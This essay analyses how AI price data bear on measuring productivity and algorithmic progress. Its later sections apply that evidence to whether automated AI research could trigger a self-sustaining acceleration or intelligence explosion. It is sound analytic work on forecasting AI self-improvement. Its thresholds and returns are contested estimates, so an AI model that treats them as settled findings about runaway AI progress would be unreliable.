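AI companies keep most of their inputs secret, but they publish what they charge for their models. Economists can calculate multifactor productivity from prices instead of quantities, so published prices can be evidence of progress even when outsiders can't count a company's chips and researchers. The calculation requires a price for output of constant quality, which nobody publishes.

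### From prices to productivity

The method starts from an identity that Hulten finds at the root of productivity accounting. The value of what producers sell equals what they pay for labour and capital, if the payment to capital includes profit. With p for the price of output, w for the wage and r for the price of capital,

p × Q = w × L + r × K

Both sides must grow at the same rate, and each side grows through higher prices or larger quantities. Moving the quantities to the left and the prices to the right gives

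growth of Q − growth of inputs = growth of input prices − growth of p

where the inputs and their prices carry cost shares as weights. The left-hand side is the growth of multifactor productivity. If a bakery pays the same as last year for flour, ovens and staff but sells the same bread for 10 per cent less, it must be making more bread from its inputs.

Or it may be accepting a smaller profit. The identity hides this possibility because r includes profit. An analyst who uses market prices for capital, such as the rental price of chips, has to add a term for the markup, which is the price of the product divided by its cost:

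productivity growth = growth of input prices − growth of output price + growth of markup

Suppose an AI company cuts the price of answers of a given quality to a fifth of what it was a year earlier. Over that year, compute, which makes up 80 per cent of the company's costs, becomes 30 per cent cheaper, and its other inputs become 5 per cent more expensive.

1. The logarithm of the output price falls by 1.61.
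2. The logarithm of input prices changes by 0.8 × (−0.36) + 0.2 × 0.05, or −0.28.
3. With a constant markup, productivity grows by 1.61 − 0.28 = 1.33, which is a factor of 3.8.

If the company also lowered its price from 3 times cost to 1.5 times cost, productivity grew only 1.9-fold. The analyst doesn't need to count chips or staff, but does need input prices, cost shares and margins, and AI companies rarely publish margins either.

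### Matched models and hedonic indexes

Statisticians mainly use two kinds of index to hold quality constant. A matched-model index compares each product's price with the price of the same product a month earlier, so a new product has no effect until its second month. A hedonic index uses a regression to separate the effect of quality from the effect of time:

log price = constant + β × quality + effect of the month

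For example, a shop sells a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory for $400 and one with 16 gigabytes for $800. A year later it has replaced them with a 16-gigabyte laptop for $400 and a 32-gigabyte one for $800. A matched-model index cannot be calculated, because the shop did not sell any model in both years. In the regression, doubling the memory doubles the price, and the price of a laptop with a given amount of memory falls by 50 per cent over the year.

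Computers are the standard historical case. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) describes how economists measured the quality of early microcomputers by clock speed, memory and hard-disk storage. A later study of microprocessors used performance scores instead. It found that the official matched-model index understated the fall in quality-adjusted prices once manufacturers largely stopped cutting the posted prices of older chips, because the index did not capture the improvement in new chips sold at similar prices.

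*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, preliminary draft, April 2026) argues that hedonic methods suit AI poorly. A hedonic regression needs a stable list of measurable characteristics, such as a laptop's memory. AI often improves in jumps, and the gains come from chips, data and model design working together, so no list of components captures them. This is a good objection to using technical characteristics such as the number of parameters, but it has less force against a regression that uses a capability score as its only measure of quality.

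### Dividing the price by the ECI

Bontadini and colleagues made a simpler adjustment, dividing each model's price by its ECI score. They collected the launch prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. Companies charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of a word. The researchers averaged each model's input and output token prices, which gave $45 per million tokens for GPT-4, their starting point.

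The fit excludes two models as outliers, the very cheap DeepSeek R1 and the very expensive GPT-5.2 Pro, and gives a quarter of the normal weight to six others that launched at premium prices. The fitted price per token fell by 24.5 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent interval from a 46 per cent fall to a 6 per cent rise. The price per token divided by the ECI fell by 38.5 per cent a year, with an interval of 14 to 56 per cent.

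A result from the economist Nicholas Oulton connects prices with productivity. In the long run, the price of AI relative to other goods falls at a rate equal to productivity growth in AI production minus productivity growth elsewhere. Using this result requires no data on input prices if AI producers and the rest of the economy use the same inputs in the same proportions. AI companies probably don't meet this condition, because they spend a much larger share of their budgets on chips than most firms do.

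Dividing by the ECI is a hedonic adjustment with the slope fixed in advance, because a model with a 1 per cent higher score counts as 1 per cent more output. But a percentage change in the ECI depends on the index's arbitrary zero, just as index points per researcher did. GPT-5 cost about $6 per million tokens by the draft's method, and its price in units of GPT-4's quality varies with the scale:

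| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio | Adjusted price of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published scale | 125.8 | 150 | 1.19 | $5.03 |
| The same scale minus 100 | 25.8 | 50 | 1.94 | $3.10 |
| Original scale of Ho and colleagues | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.66 | $3.62 |
| Ratio implied by the draft's appendix | – | – | 1.75 | $3.43 |

The last row shows a separate problem. The appendix lists each model's price index before and after the adjustment, and dividing one by the other gives the capability ratio used. GPT-5 scores 150 and has a ratio of 1.75, which implies a score of about 86 for GPT-4, 40 points below its published score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and has a ratio of 1.35, which implies about 96 for GPT-4, so no single GPT-4 score fits both models.

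The draft also illustrates its result with a fall in the token price from $45 to $21, or to about $8 after the adjustment. The $21 and $8 figures appear to belong to different models. In the appendix, $21 matches GPT-5.4 Pro, whose adjusted price is about $11, while $8 matches Claude Opus 4.6, which costs $15 before the adjustment. Even GPT-5.5 Pro, released a month after the series ends, has a published score only 1.28 times GPT-4's, and dividing $21 by that ratio gives about $16.

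Published scores rose by roughly 6 to 8 per cent a year over the period. Combined with the draft's own trend for token prices, this gives a fall in quality-adjusted prices of 29 to 30 per cent a year, instead of 38.5 per cent. *Our AI work* (Haskel, 2026), a web page by one of the draft's co-authors, also gives 30 per cent in its summary of the paper, but doesn't explain the difference.

The trend also depends heavily on its first observation, GPT-4. Claude 2.0, the next model in the series, cost $16 per million tokens in July 2023, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Repeating the regression without GPT-4 halves the yearly fall in token prices to about 12 per cent. If the regression also uses published scores, the quality-adjusted fall is just under 20 per cent. The researchers call their estimates indicative, and the data include too few models to support a stronger claim.

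### Estimating what buyers pay for capability

Zhu avoids the arbitrary zero by estimating how much more a better model costs. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a model similar to the ECI's. Shifting this scale or changing its units doesn't affect a hedonic index, just as it didn't affect the conversion of ECI points into compute.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, matched-model indexes fell by 0.07 a year in logarithms, or about 7 per cent. The hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40 per cent, with an interval of 10 to 59 per cent. Zhu divides the change into two parts:

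change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

−0.51 = 0.07 − 0.58

The average posted price rose, so the entire fall in the quality-adjusted price came from the higher quality of the models on sale. Half of the fall occurred in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The matched-model indexes showed little of it because models already on sale hardly changed in price in those months.

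The difference between the indexes changes measured output. If an AI company's revenue triples in a year, deflating it with the matched-model index gives a 3.2-fold rise in output, while deflating it with the hedonic index gives a fivefold rise. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in its consumer price index.

The hedonic estimate still depends on the spacing of the capability scale. Zhu found signs of possible contamination in six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing them left the models' ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But when he treated the capability scores as exact, removing the six benchmarks reduced the yearly fall from 0.89 to 0.38, because it halved the estimated price of extra capability. Other ways of allowing for errors in the scores gave estimates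 between 0.34 and 0.89.

His main estimate of 0.51 is the lowest of those that use all ten benchmarks. This is partly because he accounted for uncertainty by running the regression on 20 sets of plausible capability scores, generated without using the price data. This weakens the measured relationship between capability and price, so the index adjusts too little for improvements in model capability.

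Such indexes are sensitive to the source of the prices and the weight given to each listing. Zhu's first version included August 2026 and reported a fall of 0.73 a year, but he had taken that month's prices from live web pages and all the others from archives. For models with prices in both July and August, the median change was zero, so the apparent drop came from the change of source. The index also gives every listing equal weight, however few people use it. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, weighting by tokens used increased the yearly fall from 1.94 to 3.07.

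### Price per token and price per task

Customers buy tokens to get tasks done. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 1,000 tokens to solve a problem, so each solution costs one cent. Its successor costs $5 per million tokens but reasons at length and uses 4,000. The price per solution has doubled to two cents, even though the price per token has halved.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price. They collected prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and regressed this cost on the date and the benchmark score, expressed in log-odds. Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score, since a buyer looking for the best deal would choose among these.

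The cost of running GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at a constant score fell 5.3-fold a year. For mock papers from a school mathematics competition, it fell 11.7-fold. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7-fold, but it was based on only 13 observations and had a 90 per cent interval of 0.7 to 32. The researchers summarise the range as 5 to 10 times a year.

The rate of decline varied greatly with the level of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest. An earlier source, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, by amounts that varied across tasks. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower estimates partly to counting the tokens used, since reasoning models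 use so many, and partly to studying a later period and a larger sample.

Counting tokens can't explain why Zhu's estimate is so much lower still:

| Study | Price measured | Period | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bontadini and colleagues | Launch price per token, divided by ECI | March 2023 – March 2026 | 1.6 times |
| Zhu, matched models | Posted price per token | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.07 times |
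| Zhu, hedonic | Posted price per token at constant capability | January 2025 – July 2026 | 1.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark at a constant score, best deals only | April 2024 – November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |

Part of the gap comes from the choice of models. Zhu's regression covers every listing with a capability score, including expensive ones that few buyers would choose, whereas Gundlach and colleagues follow the models that offer the best value. But even when Zhu followed only the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, prices fell just 1.6- to 2.3-fold a year. The two studies also cover different periods and measure quality differently. A cheap model may match an expensive one on a single mathematics test without matching it across many benchmarks.

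In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Zhu cites a similar figure from Emberson and Roodman, who track the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. Zhu couldn't test their figure because his task prices cover only 14 of the 87 models on their frontier.

Zhu's own attempt to measure the price per task failed. He had token counts only from July or August 2026 and applied them to every earlier month, so the estimates could not reflect changes in how many tokens a model used. Depending on the method, the estimated yearly change in the logarithm of the price ranged from a fall of 0.58 to a rise of 0.79, and every interval included zero. Zhu withdrew the first version's result on task prices.

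Companies' spending on AI can rise even as the price of constant performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. Some of the apparent progress therefore reflects higher spending. Among the models that offered the best value on GPQA-Diamond, scores improved by 1.30 log-odds units a year, but by only 0.68 when they held the cost of running the benchmark constant.

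### Hardware, competition and launch prices

Even an accurate price index reflects cheaper chips and thinner profit margins as well as better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate these effects. Developers of these models publish the trained parameters, so any company can run them. Companies compete to host the same model, which should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. The difference between the price trend for all models and the trend for open-weight models therefore roughly measures how much margins have fallen on other models.

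For hardware, the researchers use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year. Dividing by the resulting factor of 1.43 leaves the contribution of algorithms:

| | Science questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in cost per year | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
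| Remainder, attributed to algorithms | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |

The similarity of the two remainders is encouraging, but both have wide intervals, from about 1.4 to 7 or 8 times a year. Both also depend on including only the best deals. For all open-weight models in the data, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.9 for mathematics and 0.85 for science, and a factor below 1 would mean that algorithms got worse. The researchers argue that the full sample understates progress because developers optimise many models for other purposes, such as speed.

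As with estimates based on training compute, the remainder includes better data and distillation. It would also include gains from hosts using their chips more fully. If hosts' margins shrank as more companies entered the market, the method would count that as algorithmic progress too.

Zhu's hedonic index implies much less algorithmic progress. If compute were the only input and became 30 per cent cheaper each year, productivity would grow by 0.51 − 0.36 = 0.15 log points a year, a factor of only about 1.2. With his lowest estimate of 0.34, it would not grow. These figures assume constant margins, and a company that improves its algorithms without passing on the savings would appear to have made no progress.

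The assumption of constant margins is especially doubtful for launch prices. A company with the best model can charge a premium until competitors catch up, while a new entrant may sell cheaply to win customers. Bontadini and colleagues reduce the weight of premium launches and exclude DeepSeek R1, whose price of $1.37 they treat as a deliberate attempt to enter the market. But deciding which launches to down-weight or exclude requires knowing the companies' costs, and the decisions aren't always consistent. They give GPT-5.4 Pro full weight but exclude its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Pro, as an outlier.

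Zhu's data contain only list prices, not the discounts that large customers negotiate. If discounts grew over the period, the prices that companies paid fell faster than his index.

### Running a model and training it

The price of a token mainly reflects the cost of running a model, not the cost of training it. If a new method let a developer train exactly the same model with half the compute, each answer would still take the same number of operations. Developers recover their training and research costs through a markup, so the saving could lower the price only by lowering that markup, which the price method assumes is constant. Training costs affect the price of open-weight models even less, because a company that hosts a published model has usually paid nothing for its training.

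Prices can even fall because a developer used more training compute. The compute needed to produce a token depends mainly on the number of parameters, while training compute also rises in proportion to the amount of training text. Suppose a developer matches an existing model's performance with a model half the size, trained on four times as much text. Training takes twice as much compute, but running the model costs about half as much. A price index would show a twofold gain, even though algorithmic efficiency, measured by training compute, had halved.

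Distillation has a similar effect, because the small model it produces is cheap to run. The threefold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to algorithms therefore doesn't confirm the threefold estimate for pre-training, even though the two numbers match.

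## How the choice of measure changes forecasts

Forecasters often want to use past productivity figures to estimate how fast AI would improve if AI systems did much of the research. For this, they need to know how much algorithmic efficiency rises when research effort rises, which is usually measured by the return to research. Small changes in how an analyst calculates this return can change a forecast from slowing progress to runaway acceleration.

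### The return to research

The return to research is the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. If efficiency rises ninefold while effort triples, the return is 2, because a ninefold rise is two triplings.

When progress is steady, this ratio has a clear meaning, which Cunningham and colleagues derive for a general production function. The Jones law of motion gives the same result more simply. With R as the research input, it is

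growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × R^λ

Taking logarithms and looking at how each side changes over time gives

growth of the growth rate of A = λ × growth of R − β × growth of A

If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, and so

growth of A ÷ growth of R = λ ÷ β

The return is therefore low if researchers duplicate each other's work (a small λ) or if improvements quickly get harder to find (a large β). An analyst can calculate the return from two growth rates without estimating λ and β separately, which would take far more data than exist for AI.

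The shortcut fails when growth is not steady. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, so the true return is 1, and efficiency and effort have both tripled every year for a long time. A laboratory then starts increasing its effort fivefold a year. At first, efficiency grows no faster than before, because the pace of discovery depends on the level of effort, which has barely changed. The measured return immediately drops to 0.68 (ln 3 ÷ ln 5), although the true return is still 1. The measured return recovers to 0.83 after one year and 0.96 after three.

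AI research may now be in such a period. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute used for coding inference suggests that effort has recently grown much faster than before. Dividing an efficiency estimate from 2024 by today's growth in effort would understate the return.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI capabilities keep improving faster and faster while outside inputs, such as human researchers and training compute, stay constant. This is a weaker condition than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Automating all AI research would not guarantee either, because improvements could get harder to find faster than the AI researchers get better at finding them.

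Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

- the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency
- the response of research effort to capability
- the response of algorithmic efficiency to research effort, which is the return to research

The product is the size of the further improvement produced by one pass through the loop, as a fraction of the original improvement. If it is 0.5, a 10 per cent improvement in algorithms eventually leads to another 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 20 per cent. If it is above 1, each further improvement is larger than the one before, and progress accelerates without outside help.

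The paper's rough calibration has three steps:

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.
2. Capability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each e-fold of efficiency, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more training compute.
3. For the product to exceed 1, each ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

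For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. To meet the condition, switching to the newer model would have to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI clearly helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI made staff four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's employees estimated in a survey, each point raised their productivity by about 9 per cent. The product of the three elasticities is then about 0.56, so the acceleration does not sustain itself.

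The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely exaggerated, and they point out that human labour is only one part of research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises effort by about 3 per cent per point. The survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so 16 points may be the wrong number to divide by.

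Their alternative method gives a similarly low result. It multiplies the cost share of research inference compute by a parameter of 0.15 to 0.3, representing how much AI labour a one-point gain in capability is worth. At the illustrative 10 per cent cost share used earlier for the research effort index, a one-point gain would add 1.5 to 3 per cent to research effort. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would require a cost share of at least 50 per cent, though the parameter comes from an outdated study.

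But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose AI made research 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points, and four times as productive by the end of the remaining six. The logarithmic gain would then be 4 per cent per point at first and 16 per cent per point later, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) similarly concludes that the gains have not reached the threshold but newer systems are likely approaching it.

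### Changing the inputs

The threshold depends on growth rates that researchers know only roughly. The first row below is the published calibration, and the others are arithmetic with the same formula and the same slope of 6.5:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effort | Return to research | Gain in effort needed per ECI point | Is 9% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.00 | 15.4% | no |
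| 10 times | 3 times | 2.10 | 7.3% | yes |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 0.37 | 41.7% | no |
| 3 times | 5 times | 0.68 | 22.5% | no |
| 10 times | 5 times | 1.43 | 10.8% | no |

The tenfold rate is Anson Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training. Cunningham and colleagues take the rate of 1.5 for small training runs from Gundlach and colleagues. If effort triples each year, the conclusion reverses once efficiency grows about sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

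But the tenfold rate does not fit with a slope of 6.5. At that slope, a tenfold gain in efficiency adds 15 ECI points, which is the best models' entire yearly gain. Growth in training compute would then have contributed nothing, even though compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year.

A consistent calculation has to change the slope along with the efficiency estimate. The next table assumes that training compute grows 4.5 times a year and research effort 3 times. For each rate of efficiency growth, it uses the slope at which compute and algorithms together account for 15 points:

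| Yearly growth in efficiency | Slope (points per e-fold) | Points from algorithms each year | Gain in effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.9 | 3.2 | 34% |
| 3 times | 5.8 | 6.3 | 17% |
| 10 times | 3.9 | 9.1 | 12% |

The range is much narrower, and 9 per cent no longer meets the condition in any row. The last column is the yearly logarithmic growth in research effort divided by the number of points that algorithms contribute. The acceleration sustains itself if a year of better algorithms adds more research effort than it took to keep those improvements coming.

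The result now depends mainly on how much training compute grew. If compute didn't grow in a year when the best models gained 15 points, algorithms contributed all 15 points, and the threshold is 7.3 per cent whatever the slope. Ho's overview for Epoch AI suggests that the year to early 2026 was close to this case. Better data on recent training runs could therefore resolve more of the disagreement than another estimate of algorithmic progress based on the old data.

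### Why the units of capability cancel out

The calibration defines capability as e^ECI, a choice with no scientific basis, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the result does not depend on it. If Epoch AI doubled every score, an e-fold gain in efficiency would add 13 points instead of 6.5, but each point would raise research effort by only half as much. Adding 100 to every score would change neither number.

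Capability can even be left out of the calculation. The 16 points between the two Claude models equal 16 ÷ 6.5 = 2.46 e-folds of effective compute, or about a 12-fold increase. Research effort rose fourfold over the same range, according to the survey. Dividing the logarithm of 4 by the logarithm of 12 gives 0.56, the same as the earlier product.

The errors cancel only if both elasticities refer to the same part of the scale. The slope of 6.5 comes from many models of different ages, whereas the 9 per cent comes from recent ones, so the errors won't cancel if a point means something different at the top of the index than in the middle. Errors from the choice of benchmarks don't cancel either. An index made up mostly of programming tests could rise quickly while models remained poor at choosing research directions, and each new point would then add less to research effort than earlier points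 did.

### Counting only researchers

Forethought's earlier *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a simpler condition. It considers a future in which AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In a software intelligence explosion, better algorithms and data alone would keep accelerating progress.

The report illustrates this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI systems become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes these two researchers six papers and the third takes four researchers 18 papers, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the model reaches infinite efficiency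 after eight months.

Progress accelerates only if each doubling of efficiency requires less than twice as much work as the last, which means a return to research above 1. The return is 0.63 (ln 2 ÷ ln 3) in the first case, where each doubling requires three times as much work as the last, and 1.71 (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.5) in the second, where it requires 1.5 times as much. This is the condition Cunningham and colleagues give, with the other two elasticities assumed to multiply to 1 because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers.

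Even a return below 1 could allow very fast progress for a time. If the return is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling would take about 35 per cent longer than the last, but AI software would still improve roughly 30-fold in just under a year. That projection ignores duplicated work. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* later included diminishing returns to parallel labour and limits on how far software can improve.

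Forethought bases its figure for the actual return mainly on Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition, which is 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile range 0.8 to 2.4). Epoch AI's central estimates in four other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. The image recognition estimate measures research input by the number of researchers, so it attributes any gains from growth in experimental compute to the researchers.

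Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give figures that show how much this matters. They estimate that after November 2022, OpenAI's staff grew by 0.85 a year in logarithms and its compute spending by 1.3, while algorithmic efficiency grew by 1.1. From OpenAI's 2024 budget, they put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. Three returns follow from these numbers:

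| What counts as input | Yearly growth of input | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Staff and compute, with two thirds of the weight on compute | 1.15 | 0.96 |
| The same, if AI labour grows but compute does not | – | 0.32 |

Counting compute as a research input lowers the return from above the threshold to just below it. The last row also accounts for the fixed stock of chips. If compute has two thirds of the weight, a tenfold increase in research labour with constant compute only slightly more than doubles research effort, so the useful return is a third of 0.96, or 0.32.

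Ho and Whitfill conclude that this correction puts all their estimates below 1. Applying it to the image-recognition estimate gives 0.47, with a range of about 0.3 to 0.8. This is only a rough illustration, because compute may have had a much smaller share in image-recognition research than at OpenAI in 2024.

Their figures could also understate the return. OpenAI draws on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than at the company. Including that research would lower input growth and raise the return. Their efficiency growth of 1.1 also corresponds to the older estimate of 3 times a year. At 10 times a year, the return would be 2.0 with both inputs and about 0.67 with fixed compute.

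### Experiments on fixed hardware

The factor of one third assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu work out the condition for an explosion with other values, for AI systems that can fully replace human researchers and become more numerous in proportion to algorithmic efficiency:

| Labour and experimental compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
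| Substitutes (elasticity above 1) | Return to research above 1 |
| Elasticity of exactly 1 | Return × labour's weight above 1, which means a return above 3 if labour's weight is one third |
| Complements (elasticity below 1) | Improvements get easier to find as algorithms advance |

They consider the last condition fairly implausible, because it would allow an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers. Whether an explosion can happen therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution, and one of their two estimates of it is above 1 while the other is below.

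The disagreement is largely about what counts as an experiment. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so AI researchers could run more of them on the same chips. This holds for experiments that aim at a fixed level of performance. But if a method has to be tested at close to the size of the largest models, Whitfill and Wu's reasoning applies. Better algorithms make the experiment and the largest training run more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of full-size experiments that fit on the chips stays the same.

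AI systems may also come to need less compute to run, so that a given stock of chips can run more AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of efficiency with its own feedback loop. This loop adds to the main one, so the two together could sustain an acceleration that the main loop alone could not. They think the second loop is currently weak, because the AI agents in METR's NanoGPT experiments soon ran out of ideas, and running more copies of such agents would not help much.

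### Does progress need larger training runs?

Training compute may also be a bottleneck, as Ho argues in Epoch AI's overview. Ho cites the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a few inventions saved more compute as training runs grew, which suggests that much of the measured progress came from using those inventions at larger scale. Models of an intelligence explosion attribute that progress to research effort, so they would overstate the return to research and predict more progress than AI researchers could make with constant training compute.

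Ho also thinks these models assume efficiency grows too slowly, and that raising the rate from 3 times a year to 10 should increase the estimated returns several-fold. By the formula for steady growth, the increase is only 2.1-fold, because the returns depend on the logarithm of that rate. With both corrections, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, but doesn't rule it out.

In a revised version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues lower their estimate of the total gain up to 2023 to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1 times a year. They attribute 88 per cent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the two scale-dependent changes. At a constant 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the whole period might be only 20-fold. They add that limits on compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, because a method that works well only in large training runs may look unremarkable in small ones.

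Cunningham and colleagues reply that technical change is directed, meaning that developers found methods for large training runs because they were planning such runs. An AI system that had to improve itself on fixed hardware could look for methods that work better in small runs, so past progress at a constant scale may understate what is possible.

Ho responds to this kind of optimism by arguing that such methods are probably hard to find, or people would have found them already. This argument is weak if few people were looking, but academic researchers with small budgets have long had a reason to look. His stronger point is that the bottleneck may apply less to data. AI systems might build better training exercises for their successors without needing larger training runs, although better data may also help more at larger scales.

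The evidence at constant compute is mixed. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer methods and data improved the efficiency of small models by a factor of about 1.57 a year, but those methods and data came mostly from people who were not trying to improve small models. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun, who had that goal, cut training time by a factor of about 5 a year on the same number of chips.

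I think the speedrun supports the reply somewhat, but less than the factor of 5 suggests. Many early records used techniques that were already known, and part of the time saved came from using the chips better. The target was also a fixed, very modest level of performance, so the contest measures how quickly people can reach an old capability, whereas an explosion would require new ones.
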